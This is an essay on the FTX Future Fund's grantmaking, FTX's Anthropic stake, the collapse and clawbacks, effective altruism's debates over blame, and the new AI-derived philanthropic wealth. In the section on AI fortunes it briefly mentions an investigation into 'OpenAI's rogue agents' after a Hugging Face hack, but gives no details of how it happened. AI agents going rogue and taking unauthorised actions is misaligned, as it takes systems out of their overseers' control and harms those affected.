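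The open call disappointed the fund. More than 1,700 people and organisations applied, and 69 of them, or 4 per cent, received money. The fund had hoped to attract technology entrepreneurs who were sympathetic but not yet involved, but most of the applications it liked came from people already in effective altruism or working on the same problems. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, although the fund wanted projects that would start small and grow. Reviewing the applications took about twice as long as staff had hoped, and they spent much of that time debating borderline cases.

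Three weeks may have been too short. A commenter asked how someone with a full-time job and no ties to the movement could produce a fundable plan in that time. The haste also caused trouble for universities. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine, told the FTX Future Fund that the university could not confirm the Foundation's tax-exempt status and would have to charge its full overhead rate unless it received proof. The call did better in biosecurity, where it turned up new projects on protective equipment and sterilising pathogens. In AI, it led to $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, to work on alignment theory.

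Staff-led grants met the fund's modest expectations. The fund thought they were good and a sensible use of staff time, but that other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway. It did not expect the channel to grow much. By that account, over half of the fund's money went to the type of grant least likely to make a difference.

By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). This was above its minimum for the year but far below $1 billion. The $160 million was the amount committed, and some of it never reached the grantees.

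### FTX's investment in Anthropic

FTX's largest financial commitment to AI was an investment made before the Future Fund opened and separate from it. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that Bankman-Fried put $500 million into Anthropic in late 2021 for a 13.5 per cent stake, which shrank as the company raised more money. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Anthropic's valuation at the time as $3.4 billion. The investment was about 25 times the total the Future Fund had given to AI by June 2022.

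After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the stake in two parts in 2024 to help repay customers. In the first sale, an investment company linked to Mubadala, which has ties to the Abu Dhabi government, agreed to pay nearly $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street nearly $100 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The remaining shares brought in $452.2 million, according to BeInCrypto. Together the sales raised about $1.34 billion, some $836 million more than FTX had paid. The first sale alone had several large buyers besides Jane Street, although Grigera Naón credits Jane Street with the whole purchase.

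Just before Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, Grigera Naón estimated the buyers' windfall at $35 billion. Bankman-Fried has criticised the administrators for selling, but their job was to repay customers, who had already waited more than a year, and they could hardly have gambled on one start-up's shares for two more years.

### What happened to the grantees

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the run exposed an $8 billion gap in their accounts. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' money illegally, and he is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that funded the grants. They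 expected the fund to break many of its promises.

Grantees still waiting for money had to find another funder or give up the work. Those with binding agreements might have a claim against FTX as creditors, but nobody knew whether anything would be left after customers recovered their deposits. Grantees who had already been paid did not know whether they could safely spend the money, since the bankruptcy estate might try to reclaim it.

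Large organisations were better able than individuals to cope with the loss of funding. The Future Fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems and had other supporters. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, also lost expected funding, but its leaders told staff they would pay for the work from other sources. Nearly half of the grants the fund had made by June were for under $50,000, and many of these were meant to help people study or change careers. The fund had been proud of persuading people to leave conventional jobs quickly, but leaving those jobs also made them more vulnerable when the money stopped.

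Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for emergency support. It recommended $753,162 to help individuals with career transitions, a figure that excludes its grants to organisations. But it had also lost confidence in its own plans, and in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* it announced a pause in most new longtermist commitments. It hoped the pause would last about a month, but it lasted more than two, until late January 2023. Open Philanthropy still made some urgent grants during that time, especially small ones, but many longtermist projects had lost one of their two largest funders and were waiting for the other.

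The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards at the end of 2022 because the whole field had less money. Bergal and colleagues calculate that the new standard would have ruled out 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Meanwhile, applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. They had been rising before the collapse, so people who had lost FTX money probably account for only part of the increase. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that met its new standard. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, wondered whether the fund should pay researchers less, and accept losing some, so that the field could better survive another shock.

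Regranting continued after the Future Fund collapsed. By mid-2023, Manifold Markets, a forecasting company in which the fund had invested $1 million through a regrantor, was running its own regranting experiments.

### Clawbacks

A clawback is a bankrupt estate's demand for the return of money the debtor paid out before it failed, so that creditors can share it. FTX's grantees faced two kinds. A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. These claims are meant to stop a failing company from favouring some creditors over others, and the recipient need not have done anything wrong. In a fraudulent transfer claim, the estate argues that the debtor moved assets out of its creditors' reach. This kind can cover payments made up to two years before the filing, a period that included the Future Fund's entire existence.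 Fraudulent transfer claims are harder to prove, and estates tend to save them for large or unusual payments, but an innocent recipient can face one too.

Charities were in an awkward position because they could not easily show that they had given FTX anything in return for its grants. Pandemic research may be valuable, but it does not add money to the estate. It was also unclear how much it mattered who had sent the money. Some grants came directly from bankrupt companies, including Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, while others came from the non-profit FTX Foundation, which had not filed for bankruptcy. US law allows an estate to pursue money through an intermediary, but it protects later recipients who gave something of value in good faith and did not know that the original transfer could be reversed. An employee paid by a charity for a year's work was therefore much safer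 than the charity itself.

The estate's lawyers identified more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. They started with the largest and worked down, and concluded that recovering the smallest would cost more than it brought in. Even so, many people and groups that had received less than $50,000 got letters asking for the money back. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the Future Fund's grants was returned.

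Effective Ventures, the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled for $26.8 million. This was the joint total for two separate charities, one in the UK and one in the US. Some press reports attribute all of it to the British charity, which was responsible for only part. The total is almost twice the grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism that the Future Fund had announced by June 2022, so it evidently covered other FTX money as well.

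Other cases led to disputes. One involved Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and to which the Future Fund had granted $2 million by June 2022. In the replies to Beckstead and colleagues, a Lightcone staff member explained why it had taken the money despite his private doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty. He thought that FTX would leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims, and that taking FTX's money would leave other funders with more to spend elsewhere. He had encouraged Lightcone to use a different lender for a property loan because he did not want a long entanglement with FTX. His caution about the loan was sensible, but taking a grant from FTX saves other funders money only if the grantee can keep it. A grantee that has to repay money it has already spent must turn to those same funders.

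For most US grantees, the risk of being sued for repayment ended in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing. The estate had until then to file a complaint against a recipient or sign an agreement with it to extend the deadline, and a letter demanding repayment was not enough. Grantees abroad may have to wait longer. In New Zealand the limit may be six years, though the estate is unlikely to hire lawyers there to recover a small grant. One grantee kept the money untouched until the deadline passed, then gave all of it to GiveWell's top charities and to GiveDirectly, which makes cash transfers to people in poverty.

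## What the FTX collapse says about longtermism and its donors

The argument over who shared the blame for FTX's fraud has continued since most of the clawbacks ended, and people have taken three main positions.

The simplest interpretation of the collapse is that Bankman-Fried committed the crime and the movement was one of his victims. A forum contributor who writes as Denis, and spent 20 years in a multinational company, defends this position in the comments on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). Denis argues that nobody in effective altruism encouraged the fraud, and that it harmed the movement as well as FTX's customers. Professional investors, who were better at reading accounts, missed it too. A donor's dishonesty also has no bearing on how dangerous AI or an engineered pandemic might be. But Denis was also giving advice on public relations. He warned that admitting mistakes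 would turn public anger on the movement, which is a reason to claim innocence whether or not the claim is true.

Others blame management rather than ideas. Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity of Effective Ventures in January 2023, writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that the organisation housed about a dozen projects under controls designed for a much smaller organisation. Neither the British nor the American charity had a chief executive before the collapse, and the only in-house lawyer had started in July 2022. Some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent. People who hold this view can still believe in longtermism while demanding better accounts and closer checks on donors.

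Ryan Carey, replying to Denis in the same discussion, thinks the ideas were partly at fault. He points out that effective altruists made up most of FTX's leadership, and that Bankman-Fried's apparent generosity and thrift gave him cover. He also calls Bankman-Fried a "risk-neutral act-utilitarian". An act-utilitarian judges each action only by its consequences, and a risk-neutral one judges a gamble only by its average result, however bad the worst could be. Longtermism seems to make such reasoning more dangerous, because the losses of a few million customers look small if another billion dollars might slightly improve the prospects of all future generations.

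Carey doubts that bad luck can explain the connection. He estimates that effective altruists are about a millionth of the world's population but have committed more than 10 per cent of the largest financial frauds in history. That percentage seems to depend on FTX alone, though, and one case cannot establish a rate. His point about ideology is stronger, because we can compare what Bankman-Fried said with what the movement's philosophers wrote.

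### Bankman-Fried's gambles and the philosophers' rules

In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would take the bet and keep taking it, provided that the value really did double. Each round raises the expected value by 2 per cent, since 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is about 22 per cent higher, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. The expected value rises only because a world that survives all ten rounds is worth 1,024 times as much.

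Grantmakers reason in a similar way when they accept that most of their bets may fail. But a failed grant loses only money that the donor chose to risk, whereas Bankman-Fried was gambling with customers' deposits without their consent. Risk neutrality may explain why he wanted to gamble on that scale, but not why he thought he could take the money.

Longtermist philosophers had argued against Bankman-Fried's view that good ends can justify harmful means. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, warns that people have often done bad things in the belief that they were doing good. MacAskill (2022), in *A personal statement on FTX*, also cited Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and an essay in which Karnofsky calls maximisation perilous. MacAskill wrote that effective altruists should reject the idea that the ends justify the means, and that anyone at FTX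 who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles.

Bankman-Fried seems to have formed his ethical views before he became involved in effective altruism. According to Carey, he argued around 2013 on the utilitarian forum Felicifia that stealing was not wrong in principle. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that he was already a utilitarian when he met MacAskill as a student that year. MacAskill persuaded him to take a highly paid job and give the money away.

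The FTX collapse counts against a crude form of utilitarianism more than against longtermism. Still, longtermism gave Bankman-Fried a reason to want almost unlimited money, and the movement gave him colleagues and credibility. MacAskill admitted that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. He had thought people were unlikely to misuse those ideas, and added, "I was probably wrong." People who believe the stakes are very large need firm rules against fraud, because those who judge each case separately will tend to overrate their own plans. The movement had published such rules, but it also had reasons to doubt that Bankman-Fried followed them.

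### The warnings from Alameda

Bankman-Fried started Alameda in late 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Almost everyone who joined early came from the effective altruism movement. In April 2018 the other managers offered to buy him out if he resigned. They had prepared a document that accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and lying for his own gain. He refused, so they left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

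In March 2023 TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others had taken their concerns about Bankman-Fried to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, and that at least three people had cautioned MacAskill. One leader complained in an email that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor", and Naia Bouscal, an early Alameda engineer, thought he had taken Bankman-Fried's side. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had already described a discussion inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, where Bankman-Fried sat on the board until 2019. MacAskill still recommended Bankman-Fried in 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him as a possible partner, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

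TIME's sources do not say they warned anyone about a specific crime. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after the dissenters had left. An early Alameda employee writes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that people who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand how it would treat customers' money. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which may have made it easier to see the quarrel as personal.

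Even so, the leaders knew enough to ask for audited accounts and to stop vouching for Bankman-Fried's character, though they could not have foreseen an $8 billion fraud. Mac Aulay's colleagues had complained of dishonesty and sloppy accounting, and Bouscal recalls that Bankman-Fried kept the firm's own capital and its trading capital in one pool. FTX later failed in much the same way. The leaders also had an interest in believing the best of him. By TIME's count, the Future Fund gave about $33 million to three organisations connected to MacAskill.

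MacAskill gave his own account in April 2024. He had drafted a post soon after the collapse, but says his lawyers opposed publishing it. When he felt ready to speak by March 2023, investigators working for Effective Ventures objected that he might influence other witnesses. He discussed the warning signs at length in Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* (2024). He recalled complaints that Bankman-Fried managed badly and took too many risks, and said he heard about the Alameda dispute only afterwards. TIME's sources remember warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty too, some of them given before the April confrontation at Alameda. No published inquiry has settled which account is right.

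### What the inquiries left out

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Halperin (2023), who led the investigation and had been a federal prosecutor for 11 years, publicly confirmed this finding. Effective Ventures will not publish the details, partly to protect witnesses' confidentiality and its own legal privileges.

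Robinson says that one aim of the investigation was to learn whether anyone should lose an influential position because of their conduct, but the published finding covers only whether people knew of the crime, not whether anyone should have acted on the 2018 complaints. Mintz's client was Effective Ventures, not the whole movement, so nobody had asked the firm to judge how Open Philanthropy handled the warnings to Karnofsky.

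The UK regulator, the Charity Commission, examined in its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) whether the trustees of the British charity had protected its money and how they had governed it. The Commission praised them for acting quickly after the collapse but found weaknesses in the charity's earlier governance. Beckstead was a trustee while running the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was a trustee while advising the Future Fund without pay. It was not always clear who they were acting for. Until October 2022, new trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts of interest, and the charity had not followed its own financial policies as its income grew. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX's money or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests.

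Effective Ventures (2024) described this as a finding of "no wrongdoing", which is fair to the trustees but gives little weight to the weak controls. The Commission's head of investigations said in Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) that it had wanted to make sure the charity had protected itself against financial and reputational damage. The inquiry's scope did not include what the trustees had heard about Bankman-Fried in 2018, or the separate American charity, which appears to have repaid most of the joint settlement with FTX's estate.

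Carey and others therefore want a wider inquiry. A former member of the American charity's board, who resigned over leaders' conduct before and after the collapse, has called for outsiders to carry one out and publish the results. Robinson opposes this, arguing that witnesses would have legal and reputational reasons not to cooperate, and that an investigator who promised them anonymity could not publish enough to restore trust. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees. These are good reasons to doubt that another inquiry would uncover more about the fraud, but weaker reasons not to ask a handful of leaders what they heard in 2018 and what they did about it.

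Robinson also doubts that Effective Ventures' new checks would have caught FTX. Its staff now look into anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and they give more weight to character than before. But their screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct. He thinks finding the fraud would have taken a financial audit by experts. Most charities couldn't demand an audit from every donor, but they could reasonably ask for one from a donor who supplies a large part of their budget.

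### A damaged name and a growing budget

Berger told Smith in 2026 that the effective altruist label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point". He still believes in using reason and evidence to help others, and Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure, but he stressed that many of his staff come from outside the movement. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) called the movement "nearly discredited" after FTX and said it was still reckoning with Bankman-Fried. These are impressions from people who follow philanthropy closely, and they don't measure how much of the public connects effective altruism with FTX or whether opinion has recovered since 2022.

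Donors are certainly still giving. Coefficient's 2026 commitments to AI safety were on course to be about six times those of 2024, and some AI workers have begun giving independently. *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that donors tied to the industry gave about $40 million to farm animal causes in the first seven months of the year. But donors can support such causes without calling themselves effective altruists, so their gifts are poor evidence that effective altruism's reputation has recovered. Rapid progress in AI may simply have made them more willing to overlook the damage.

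### Fortunes made from AI

FTX's collapse did so much damage because longtermist projects had only two very large funders. AI companies may now create many more. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion, which Berger rounds up to $40 billion. Fore cites a lower estimate of $300 billion, which would provide $30 billion a year at the same rate.

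These estimates depend on how fast donors give as well as on share prices. In a July 2026 debate with Berger in Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that rich people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 per cent of their wealth a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield about $4–6 billion a year. Reich fears that advisers will steer Anthropic's newly rich employees towards donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20 per cent a year on average, but Reich pointed out that some accounts can still sit untouched for decades.

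Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought some of this money closer to being available. KQED reports that the company has promised 5 per cent of its shares, in addition to the cofounders' personal pledges. The shares will go to a fund described in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), and the board can add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so an outside evaluator funded by it would be taking money from a company it might have to criticise.

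TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes the kind of scrutiny that could lose funding if AI shares crashed, just when people most wanted it. After the Hugging Face hack, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Anthropic's share price has already moved quickly. It fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, but by 4 December, Fortune reported, it was about 45 per cent above it.

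The danger is mostly in the future, because Coefficient's AI grants still come mainly from Good Ventures and its Facebook fortune. But funders are already planning around the new money. Reid (2026) explains in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures are spending faster because they expect much more funding in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from others. They are at least committing Good Ventures' own money, whereas some of Effective Ventures' projects spent what FTX had only promised. A grantee that expands now and counts on Anthropic's shareholders to pay later would be taking a risk closer to the one FTX's grantees took.

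One reply is that there will be many more donors. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations like his. Having more donors would protect grantees from another Bankman-Fried, since one person's arrest or change of heart could not end everyone's giving. It would protect them less from a fall in the market, because donors who all hold Anthropic shares would become poorer at the same time. To spread the risk, the donors would have to sell some of their shares early.

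Coefficient has also tried to remove its financial interest in AI companies. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. In October 2026 the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that Coefficient would donate any shares it received from these investments to the foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will profit when a company they have funded does well, which should make Coefficient's work on AI policy more credible. The policy does not apply to outside donors' shares, which account for much of the expected money. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but that claim will be harder to maintain if Anthropic's employees become some of his largest donors.

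### Reich's democratic objection

Reich objects to the power of large donors, so having more of them would not satisfy him. In Asterisk, a magazine that Coefficient partly funds, he describes large-scale philanthropy as private wealth used for public influence, with help from the tax system. He imagines Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try it in American schools. Reich says he also has ideas about education while exercising, but lacks the money to act on them. He thinks philanthropists can justify their role by paying for long experiments that governments and markets would not attempt, then asking voters or legislators to adopt the ones that work.

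Berger thinks a large gift, much like a small one, is someone's attempt to act on their own idea of a good world, and that Reich demands too much public justification for it. He also argues that democracies neglect people who cannot vote in them. Children in poor countries who need a malaria vaccine have no American representative to call, and people who would move to a city if it built more homes cannot vote in its elections. Longtermists can extend this argument to future generations. Reich answers that people may express their values as they like, but that this does not entitle them to a tax subsidy or to so little accountability.

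Berger has the stronger argument on malaria, where researchers can check whether a programme saved lives and the alternative may be no help at all. His reply is less convincing on AI policy, because future people cannot complain if a funder misjudges what is good for them, and laws on AI bind citizens who can vote now. Reich warns that the danger grows as philanthropists try to change public policy, and he regards forecasts about the next 300 years as largely guesswork. Yet he wants AI's new rich to give their money away, and he recommends Coefficient as one place to send it. His objection has force against a grant to campaign for a particular law, but little against a grant for a published test of AI systems' hacking abilities, which leaves governments free to decide what to do with the results.
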